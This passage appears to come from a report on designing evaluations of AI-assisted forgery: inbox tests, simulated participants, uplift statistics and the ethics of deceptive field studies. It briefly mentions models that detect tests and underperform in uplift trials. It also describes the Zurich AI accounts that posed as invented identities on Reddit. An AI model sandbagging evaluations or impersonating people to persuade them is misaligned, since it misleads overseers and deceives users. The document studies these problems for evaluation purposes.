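Researchers could adapt the DeepMind design to test fabrications by replacing the conversation with an inbox. Participants who do the target's job, or used to, would have limited time to work through routine messages, genuine notices and forged ones. They could check anything they doubted and would earn more for correct decisions.

Researchers have already built much of this kind of test for phishing. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants played an employee and had 15 minutes to manage the character's mailbox in an imitation of Microsoft Outlook, with a timer on the screen. They first learned what their character would know, such as the format of the company's email addresses. They also had to deal with emails without links, partly so that they wouldn't guess the study was about links.

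In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), university students and staff played temporary office workers handling emails about a club's event. They weren't told that some of the messages were phishing. The inbox held 20 emails when the workload was low and 30 when it was high, with four phishing emails in each. Adding emails is a simple way to vary time pressure, but it also lowers the share of phishing emails from 20% to 13%. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of workload should keep that share constant.

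For the kettle company, the participants would be quality managers. Each might get 30 messages in 40 minutes, including four genuine recall notices and two forged ones. For each notice, they could stop the production line, file the notice, forward it to the legal department, search the agency's list of recalls or telephone the agency, where a member of the research team would answer. The software would record the time of every step.

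Payment should reflect the losses that a real manager would weigh. With *p*, *C* and *L* as in the railway example (the chance that a notice is genuine, the loss from acting on a forgery and the loss from ignoring a genuine notice) and *k* as the cost of a check that always reveals the truth, the expected costs of the three choices are:

> stop at once: (1 − p)C
> ignore: pL
> check first: k

Suppose *C* is $2, *L* is $8 and *k* is 50 cents. A manager who wants to keep as much of the bonus as possible should stop the line at once only if *p* is above 75%, ignore the notice if *p* is below about 6%, and check if *p* is in between. If a check costs $1.50 instead, the threshold for stopping at once falls to 25%. If checking is impossible, it falls to 20%. The same forgery could therefore succeed or fail depending on whether managers can check it and how much a check costs.

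An evaluator should run the test several times, make checking harder in some runs than in others, and report each result. Participants could be charged a fee to check, but a two-minute phone call while other messages pile up would be more realistic. If checks were free and instant, nearly everyone would check, and every model would look harmless. Locking the browser, as DeepMind did, would make the forgeries look more dangerous than they are.

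To detect a rise in the action rate from 20% to 30% with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 290 decisions on forged notices from each of the two models being compared. If each manager sees two forgeries, that takes at least 145 managers per model, and somewhat more because one person's two decisions will tend to be similar. Giving every manager one forgery from each model would reduce the number needed. Adding more forgeries to each inbox would also save money, but the managers would soon realise what the study was about.

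Even a well-run inbox test can't reproduce all the pressures of a real job. A manager who worries about having to explain to a director why the factory stood idle for four hours may check far more often than a participant who risks losing $8. The test is therefore better for comparing models, or rules about when to check, than for predicting how many real production lines would stop.

### Simulated people

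Recruiting hundreds of quality managers is slow, so evaluators may want language models to play the targets. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *CogManip*, using 1,000 scenarios in which someone asks an AI assistant for advice, for example about a purchase or a career. They mainly used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the scenarios from a few handmade examples, then screened the results by hand. They ran each scenario with 13 models as the assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the person in all 13,000 conversations. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies and rated how well the simulated person had resisted.

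Two of these strategies, inventing facts and faking authority, are ones a forger depends on, and neither is on DeepMind's list of cues. Both were rare, with average scores below 1, but each extra point was associated with a drop in resistance of more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, among the steepest for any strategy. Rare strategies could therefore do more damage than common ones, which would be another reason not to judge a model by how often it manipulates.

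The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the setup itself produces part of the result. The assistant's instructions list the person's weaknesses, and GPT-4o's instructions give the person a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targets one. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and resistance, but the same judge produced both scores in a single reading. A judge who thinks a conversation is manipulative will tend to conclude that it had an effect. The correlation also uses averages over 200 conversations, which hide most of the variation between individual conversations.

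Human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations. Once adjusted for each person's scoring habits, their totals had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, though Yue and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence of consistency.

DeepMind's experience also suggests caution about simulated participants. When Akbulut and colleagues used them in place of real people in the policy task, the share of responses containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. Part of the increase might also come from the instructions, since the researchers could push the model harder when no real person was involved. In either case, using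 simulated people changed the behaviour of the model under test, which is a separate problem from whether they respond to manipulation as real people would.

This is less of a problem for a forged notice, because the model writes it before anyone replies. But there is little reason to assume that a simulated manager would react to the finished document as a real manager would. People and AI judges make different errors when they assess documents, and a simulated manager cannot consult colleagues and does not risk losing a job.

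Simulated managers would still be useful for rehearsing the test before the evaluator pays anyone to take part. Rehearsals could show that a scenario is impossible to finish in 40 minutes, or that one of the "genuine" notices contradicts the agency's list of recalls. Before using simulated managers for more than rehearsal, the evaluator should give them and real managers the same inbox and compare their action rates for each model's forgeries and each level of effort required to check a notice. If the simulated managers stop the line twice as often as the real ones, but both groups' action rates put the models in the same order, the simulations could help to decide which models to test on people.

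## Measuring uplift over what people can already do

If 30% of quality managers stop the production line after reading a model's forged recall notice, the model is good at forgery, but it doesn't necessarily add risk. Forgers such as those behind the 2004 Bush papers succeeded without generative AI, and an amateur with a word processor and a free day might also fool 30% of managers. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) make a similar point about social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. Attackers automated it long before language models, and what is new is how easily non-experts can do it.

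A study of weapons planning shows how much a model's ability can differ from the uplift it gives people. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with little scientific training plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. Specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. Yet only the radiological plans made with the model met the study's test for a material improvement over those made with a search engine.

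### Whom to compare with whom

A full test of forged recall notices would compare six groups: novices without generative AI, novices with an older or openly available model, novices with the tested model, experts alone, experts with the tested model, and the tested model alone. Few evaluators would have the resources to test all six, so they need to know what each comparison measures.

| Group | Compared with | Question |
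|---|---|---|
| Novices with the tested model | Novices without generative AI | How much does generative AI help an amateur? |
| Novices with the tested model | Novices with an older or open model | What does this release add to what amateurs can already get? |
| Novices with the tested model | Experts alone | Can the model make up for a lack of skill? |
| Experts with the model | Experts alone | Does it make skilled forgers more dangerous? |
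| Model alone | Novices with the tested model | Does the person help or get in the way? |
| Model alone | Experts alone | Could an automated system replace a skilled forger? |

The phishing experiment answers only the last of these questions. Automated emails and an expert's email each drew clicks from 54% of recipients, but the experiment included no novices, so it can't show how much the AI would have helped one.

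Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, came closer to the full set. They compared novices who could use several models, novices with only the internet, experts without AI, and models alone. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, experts 33% and the best model alone 49%, so the novices were lowering the models' scores. In penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer network), a person can be essential. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), an AI agent working alone never got a foothold on any machine inside the target network. Nobody knows which pattern forgery follows. The model might write a better notice alone, but a person may be more likely to spot that the kettle's model number doesn't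 exist.

Comparisons with experts are useful for ruling out danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common reasoning that if a novice with the model still performs well below expert level on key tasks, the model has probably not removed the barrier of lacking expertise. This reasoning works less well for forgery than for virology, because an amateur's recall notice may already be good enough to fool a busy manager.

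All the groups also need the same information. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that attack scenarios written by people succeeded 84.3% of the time, while the best ones written by models succeeded only 31.3% of the time. But the people had help from anti-fraud specialists, and the models received only a subject area and a difficulty level. Because of this, and because the targets were AI agents, the result is weak evidence about whether people are better than models at deceiving a quality manager.

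### With or without earlier AI

Developers disagree about whether to compare a new model with a world without generative AI or with the models people already have. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

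Evaluators have good reason to compare a new model with existing ones, because a forger turned away by one chatbot can use another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing an open model adds very little risk if the model only copies an ability that is already cheap and easy to get.

Small increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one. Suppose that novices without AI stop 10% of production lines, and that each of five successive models raises the figure by four percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, although the action rate has tripled to 30%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it especially dangerous for open-weight models, whose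 developers can't withdraw them after release. An evaluator who tests both novices without AI and novices using existing models can report the increase over each group, and it would be unwise to rely on the comparison with existing models alone.

### Three ways to express the gain

Let *p*₀ and *t*₀ be the action rate and the working time per notice in the comparison group, and *p*₁ and *t*₁ the same figures with the model. There are three common measures of uplift:

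> difference = p₁ − p₀
> ratio = p₁ / p₀
> change in time per success = (t₀ / p₀) / (t₁ / p₁)

The third works equally well with money instead of time. Any of them can show that a model makes people worse at the task, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement.

Reporting uplift as a ratio can make a trivial change look serious. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 10% to 30% are both threefold, but over 1,000 notices the first means two more stopped production lines and the second means 200 more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason, and notes that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Odds ratios make an increase look larger still. Zhang and colleagues describe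 novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly a 3.5-fold increase.

The next table gives invented results for the kettle company. Time means a person's working time, and the last column is that time divided by the action rate.

| Group | Action rate | Time per notice | Time per stopped line |
|---|---|---|---|
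| Novices without generative AI | 10% | 6 hours | 60 hours |
| Novices with an older model | 25% | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Novices with the tested model | 30% | 10 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Experts alone | 30% | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Experts with the model | 30% | 10 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Model alone | 25% | Almost none | Almost none |

The model has made novices as good as experts, while the experts' own action rate hasn't changed. A developer who tested only experts could accurately report no uplift in results, and one who tested only novices could accurately report that the action rate had tripled. The experts do save time, since each stopped line now takes them 33 minutes of work instead of 10 hours, an 18-fold reduction.

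The improvement is much larger for novices. In 60 hours, a novice working by hand can write 10 notices and expect to stop one line. With the model, the same person can write 360 notices and expect to stop 108. Successes per working hour rise 108-fold because each notice is 3 times as likely to be acted on and takes 1/36 of the time to write. The gain over a novice using the older model is only 1.8-fold.

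The assumed time saving, from six hours to ten minutes (36-fold, or 97%), is large but not absurd. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, reports that models produce personalised messages 96% faster than people. But phishing emails are shorter than official notices, and the timings from the phishing experiment imply only about a 12-fold saving. Using 12 instead of 36 reduces the 108 to 36.

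### Why 108 is probably too high

The 108-fold figure assumes that a forger can deliver every notice and that managers stay as trusting as they were at the start. It also counts only writing time. Finding the right manager's address and sending the email take the same time with or without the model, so they reduce the gain more as writing gets faster. If these tasks add 20 minutes per notice, the total time falls from 380 minutes to 30, and the gain shrinks from 108-fold to 38-fold.

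The number of targets also limits the gain. If only 40 plants make kettles and each will consider one notice, the forger with the model can expect to stop 12 lines instead of 108. The forger working by hand still stops one in 60 hours, so the gain over that period is 12-fold. Successes per hour worked would still be 108 times as high, because the forger with the model would finish in less than seven hours. An evaluator has to say which figure they are reporting, and a safety agency worried about stopped production lines will care more about the 12-fold gain.

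Managers then become suspicious. Suppose that the first ten notices stop three lines, the real agency publishes a warning, and the action rate for the other 30 notices drops to 2%. The forger can then expect to stop 3.6 lines in total. If a forger has only one possible target, as the sender of a forged leak might, the extra volume doesn't help and the gain is just the threefold rise in the action rate.

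Making forgery faster can also increase the number of forgers, an effect that none of these figures includes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from how long it takes to cause harm and how much time potential attackers are willing to spend. Suppose two people with a grudge against the kettle company would spend 60 hours to stop a line, but 50 people would spend half an hour. A model that cuts the work from 60 hours to half an hour then produces 25 times as many potential forgers. A test of the model can measure the hours, but the number of people willing to spend them has to come from another source, such as crime records, and will be much less certain.

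### How many notices a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a real difference. When two groups are the same size, the approximate number of independent decisions that an evaluator needs from each is

> n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / d²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, *z*₁ depends on how strict the test is (1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level), and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). An evaluator needs about 170 decisions per group to tell an action rate of 40% from one of 55%, and about 60 per group to tell 10% from 30%, as in the kettle example.

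Showing that a model is as good as an expert takes more than finding no significant difference, because the test may have been too small to detect one. The evaluator has to choose a margin and show that the model is worse by no more than that. If the true action rate is 54% in both groups, showing that the model is at most ten percentage points worse requires about 310 decisions per group, using a one-sided test at the 5% level (*z*₁ = 1.645, *d* = 0.10). The phishing experiment had about 25 people per group.

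Whether a study can detect uplift also depends on guessing the baseline correctly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. When planning the trial, they assumed that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) did so with the internet alone and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with AI. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A study of recall notices could have the same problem. If the true action rates were 2% and 6%, the ratio would still be three, but the evaluator would need about 370 decisions per group instead of 60. A small pilot with real managers could check the baseline first.

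The researchers recorded how far each person in the trial got. The group with AI did no better at the end, but it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. For a forged notice, the equivalent steps would be escalation, a request for verification and a provisional halt.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample size from 170 to about 290. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how people use AI and give up on formal hypothesis tests. Such descriptions help explain why a forgery failed, but developers need numerical results to determine whether the action rate has crossed a threshold.

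### One author, many notices

The formula counts independent decisions, and most practical designs produce fewer of them than they seem to. Ten notices by the same novice will share that person's strengths and mistakes. If the novice doesn't know how a regulator numbers its recalls, all ten will have the same flaw. Ten decisions by one manager are related too, because some managers stop the production line for any notice and others call the agency about every one.

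A standard correction divides the number of decisions by the *design effect*:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, *m* is the number of notices per author and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two notices by the same author. Suppose 17 novices write ten notices each, a different manager reads each one, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the 170 decisions carry about as much information as 61 independent ones. Having 170 novices write one notice each would avoid this loss, but recruiting and training them would cost far more. A reasonable compromise is to have many authors write two or three notices each, spread the notices across many managers, and use a statistical model with separate terms for the author and the reader.

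The extreme case is a single document, such as the experts' one email in the phishing experiment. Sending it to 1,000 people would have measured that email's appeal very precisely but revealed hardly anything about how well experts write phishing emails in general. A similar problem arises if the evaluator gives a model only one set of instructions. All 170 of its notices then depend on how well somebody wrote those instructions, so they aren't 170 independent attempts. Several people should therefore write instructions independently.

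Managers who work together can also influence one another. The *Principles and Guidelines* advise matching the unit of randomisation to how participants might interfere with each other. If managers at one plant talk at lunch, the evaluator should assign each plant as a whole to one condition, and the number of plants then matters more than the number of managers.

### Who counts as a novice

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields including biology, computer security and education. The studies discussed had a median of 110 participants. Many of the difficulties described in the paper would also affect a test of forgery, although forging a notice takes hours and some of the studies took months.

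Evaluators can't recruit real criminals, so they use substitutes. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum level of education for novices, and a maximum for each type of weapon, so that "novice" meant roughly the same thing throughout the study. For recall notices, a novice might be an office worker who writes fluently but has never worked for a regulator or as a graphic designer. Experts are harder to define. Former agency staff know how a notice should read, and professional penetration testers know how to deceive an employee, but few people will have both skills.

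Skill with AI matters as much as skill at the task. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone from an AI company who expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance earlier experience with language models across their groups.

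How much training to give novices, like how much effort to put into elicitation, depends on whether the evaluator wants to know what amateurs can do today or what they might manage in a year or two. Paskov and colleagues report that studies often confuse these questions. Training a random half of the novices would be sensible, and would also show how much the training adds.

The task materials can also hide uplift by giving every novice the help a model would provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 53% on one long virology task, while those without scored 58%. The researchers suspect this was because everyone had received the scientific paper that described the method, though they had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. Giving every novice genuine recall notices could have the same effect, because the model may help most with finding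 and understanding the agency's format. The kettle scenario provides a few published notices, so the evaluator should either justify that choice or let some novices search for them.

Finally, a forger may ask a model to improve a draft rather than write the whole notice. Gupta and colleagues tested both uses, and the results for writing and revising were sometimes opposite. To test revising, they had one group make a plan without the model and revise it with the model's help the next day. But no group revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from sleep and extra time. A test of forged notices should include a group that revises without the model.

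### Time limits and incentives

Unequal time limits can create or hide uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave their experts 15 to 30 minutes per question but gave their novices ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The experts might have kept their lead with more time. *Beyond Automation* avoided this problem by giving all 40 participants eight hours. It also gave them identical equipment and paired similar people before randomly giving one of each pair access to AI.

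For recall notices, every group could have the same working day and stop whenever they think the notice is ready. The software would record when they stop so that the evaluator can calculate the time per success. Participants paid by the hour have no reason to finish quickly. A bonus for each manager they fool makes them work harder, but it also gives those without AI a reason to cheat.

### Forbidden tools and reluctant volunteers

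Keeping a comparison group away from AI is usually harder than keeping a drug from the control group in a trial, because almost anyone can open a chatbot. Hong and colleagues issued laptops that blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Search engines now include AI answers too, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that these can contaminate the comparison group.

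Cheating in the group without AI makes the model look less dangerous. If a fifth of these novices secretly use the tested model, their group's action rate rises from 10% to 14%, and the apparent ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1. Besides blocking sites, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. The evaluator can then exclude those who admit it and check how much the result changes.

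Other people refuse to do some tasks without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found this in a study of experienced programmers, who submitted their own tasks and then learned at random whether they could use AI for each. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR considers its estimate of the speed-up unreliable and probably too low. An evaluator of forgery can avoid this bias by assigning the task, but people who rely on AI may still decline to join or drop out when they learn which group they are in. The evaluator should report how many people left each group.

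### Models that change during the study

Commercial models can change without notice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a model that kept its name but began refusing more requests after an update that the researchers couldn't reverse. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the AI group's set of models changed during the trial. This is realistic, since a real forger would also switch to a better model, but the result doesn't describe any one model. An evaluator who wants to know about a particular model should record its exact name and settings, test all the groups over the same period, and get the developer to keep that version available.

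Slow studies may also be out of date by the time they finish. METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out during the biology trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A forgery test that takes each novice a day should be much quicker to run, so the evaluator could include both an older model and the newest one with little extra work.

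*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model able to distinguish tests from real use may also underperform in an uplift trial. A novice who types "the study says I have to write a recall notice" gives the model an obvious clue that it is being tested. The evaluator can ask participants to stay in character, and should search the chat records afterwards for signs that the model detected the test.

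## The ethics of deceiving people in order to test a model

People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. A quality manager who has just read a consent form about forged recall notices will examine the next notice closely, so the measured action rate will be too low. An unwarned manager will react naturally, but may waste a day, stop a real production line or get into trouble with the company. Evaluators have to decide how much realism to give up to avoid these harms.

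### Consent and its exceptions

American research ethics rests largely on three principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, normally by asking for their informed consent. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing any remaining harm against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, so that one group doesn't carry them for the benefit of another.

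A federal regulation called the Common Rule applies these principles to research that US government agencies conduct or fund. Under the version revised in 2018, an ethics board may let researchers withhold information from participants, or skip consent altogether, if five conditions hold:

- The research carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
- Researchers could not practicably do it without the change to consent.
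- If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The change does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, researchers tell participants more afterwards.

A field test of forged recall notices would fail the first condition. To tell an action rate of 20% from one of 30%, an evaluator would have to send real factories 290 notices from each of two models. At those rates, managers would stop 145 production lines. If each stoppage cost $200,000, the total would be $29 million, and some managers might lose their jobs.

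Researchers can also ask people to agree in advance to be deceived, without telling them how. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults from most of its requirements, but a deceptive experiment qualifies only if participants have agreed to be misled about its nature or purpose. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, calls its approach "authorized deception". Participants consented to the study and learned about the incentive in a full debriefing. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone in the groups exposed to false claims received a corrective debriefing before leaving. People in Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment had less warning, because they had agreed only to receive marketing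 emails.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain a deception by the end of data collection and to let participants withdraw their data. Withdrawals can bias the result, because people who were fooled have more reason to withdraw. Suppose that 87 of 290 managers (30%) stop the line, and that after the debriefing 22 of them withdraw, along with 10 of the other 203. The action rate among those who remain is 65 out of 258, or 25%. The evaluator should report how many people withdrew from each group and calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Here the rate among all 290 could range from 22%, if none of the 32 who withdrew had stopped the line, to 33%, if all of them had.

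The Common Rule protects only living people *about whom* a researcher obtains information. If a researcher writes to a company under a false name to learn about its procedures, the employee they deceive may not count as a research subject. A private AI developer that takes no federal money usually does not have to follow the rule.

### Emails that read like legal threats

In 2021 Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton and Gunes Acar of Radboud University studied how websites comply with two privacy laws, the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA. Both laws let people ask what data a company holds about them, but few websites publish how they answer these requests.

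According to the study's own account of its method, hosted by Princeton University, an automated system chose websites from a list of popular ones and from datasets of sites that track visitors. It then estimated how likely it was to have found the right email address for each site. If the likelihood was fairly high, it sent a message describing the study. If the likelihood was very high, it sent up to several deceptive messages that imitated questions from ordinary users.

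These messages asked for an answer within 45 days and didn't mention Princeton or research, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. Some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit. Jeff Kosseff, who taught cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, publicised the problem on Twitter. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes the complaint that even a lawyer with more than ten years in privacy law would need to do some research before replying, and that many small businesses would have to pay outside lawyers.

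The researchers compared their method to "secret shopper" studies, in which someone poses as a customer to see how a business behaves. They had not asked for personal information, did not plan to name any website, and knew of no bad consequences for sites that ignored the emails. Princeton's ethics board had decided the study was not human subjects research. But the recipients knew none of this, so they could not assume it was safe to ignore the emails.

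The team had stopped sending emails on 15 December. Mayer then apologised, accepted responsibility as the senior researcher and promised to write up the episode as a case study for teaching. The team sent recipients a follow-up telling them to disregard the earlier messages. By 31 December it had deleted every response, so the work site operators had put into answering was wasted.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study may also have made it harder for real people to use their rights under these laws, presumably because websites would be more suspicious of later requests.

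Of the three disputed cases, this one is closest to a forged notice. The emails had no official seal and didn't impersonate an agency, but they still frightened people, which the researchers had not intended or expected. An evaluator who plans to send something that looks official should expect a stronger reaction, and should first show it to a few consenting people who have the same job as the target.

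### Flawed patches for Linux

Anyone can propose a change, or patch, to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and developers called maintainers review each one. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether somebody could get maintainers to accept a security hole by hiding it in an apparently helpful patch. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit".

University of Minnesota researchers sent their test patches to Linux in August 2020. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four, one of which turned out to be valid. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports five, sent from two fake accounts. None of the flawed code reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did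 not successfully insert buggy patches*.

The main harm came later. In April 2021, other researchers at the university sent patches that were poor but turned out to have been made in good faith. A senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. Developers could no longer trust the university's earlier work, so they had to review 435 contributions again (*Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, Tom's Hardware), about a hundred for every fake patch.

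Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* covered the researchers' apology. They defended themselves by saying that they had meant to make Linux safer, and that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches.

Readers argued about the ethics of the University of Minnesota study in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux Foundation advisory board's findings. One thought it absurd to compare a bad patch to a medical experiment, and pointed out that employers send their staff fake phishing emails without asking each person. Another replied that someone senior has authorised those emails and that staff have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems. One of the researchers who had first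 complained about the study added that wasting people's time is also a harm.

As in a phishing exercise, the researchers could have asked a few of the project's leaders for permission without telling the maintainers who reviewed the patches. Those leaders could then have limited the number of patches, made sure that none went further and vouched for the university's other work.

The researchers withdrew their paper, and the university conceded that the project was "inappropriately designed". The advisory board recommended that the university review patches internally before sending them, and planned to write guidance for researchers who work with kernel developers.

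### AI accounts on ChangeMyView

People on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,500 replies there.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, another model chose one, and the system posted it after a random delay. To personalise some replies, a model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for this step falsely stated that the users had consented.

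The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the accounts claimed a personal or professional identity in 43% of them and appealed to first-hand experience, which no AI account could have had, in 65%.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that ChangeMyView's users had asked for opposing arguments, that a person had checked every comment for harmful content, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but thought the subject was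 important enough to justify it.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell that studies online communities, worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are talking to bots. Others were concerned for the groups whose members the accounts had impersonated. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, said in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the science was also dubious. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* gives some reasons to doubt the science, including the lack of controls for trolls, deleted posts and other bots.

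An ethics committee had seen the plan in 2024 and considered it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported that the researchers did not take it. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

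The university at first defended the work, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, although it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so the researchers were responsible. It also promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

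### Whether the secrecy was necessary

All three teams believed that asking first would have spoiled the result. A more recent experiment shows that a general warning need not spoil it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot. The consent form included a warning that they might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

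The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. Everyone had received the same warning, so the warning didn't make people immune to persuasion. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reduced the effects, but the study had no unwarned group with which to measure any reduction. Participants had also been using the chatbot for about four weeks before the covert arguments began, and many had probably stopped thinking about the consent form by then.

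This experiment doesn't answer the Zurich team's exact question, because its participants knew they were talking to an AI. To answer it, researchers could set up a private debating forum whose members agree that some accounts may not be human. The forum would be smaller and less natural than Reddit, but its members would have chosen to take part. The researchers could also find out who the members were and whether their opinions had really changed, which a delta from an anonymous account can't show.

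As in a realism test, an evaluator can measure the effect of a warning by giving it to a random half of the participants. All participants would consent to receiving some messages that may mislead them, but only the warned half would learn that the false ones are recall notices. If both groups act at similar rates, vigilance is probably not distorting the result much. If the rates differ widely, managers who are given no warning at all may act at a higher rate than either group.

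### Experiments on public officials

Many social scientists think that officials have a weaker claim to be left alone than private citizens do, because officials use public power and the public needs to know how well they use it. Researchers have long written to legislators and election offices as invented constituents, using names that suggest different races, to see whether officials treat people equally. They hide the test because an official who knew about it would probably treat everyone well. The Common Rule exempted surveys and interviews of public officials, even when the answers could damage their reputations, until the 2018 revision removed that exemption.

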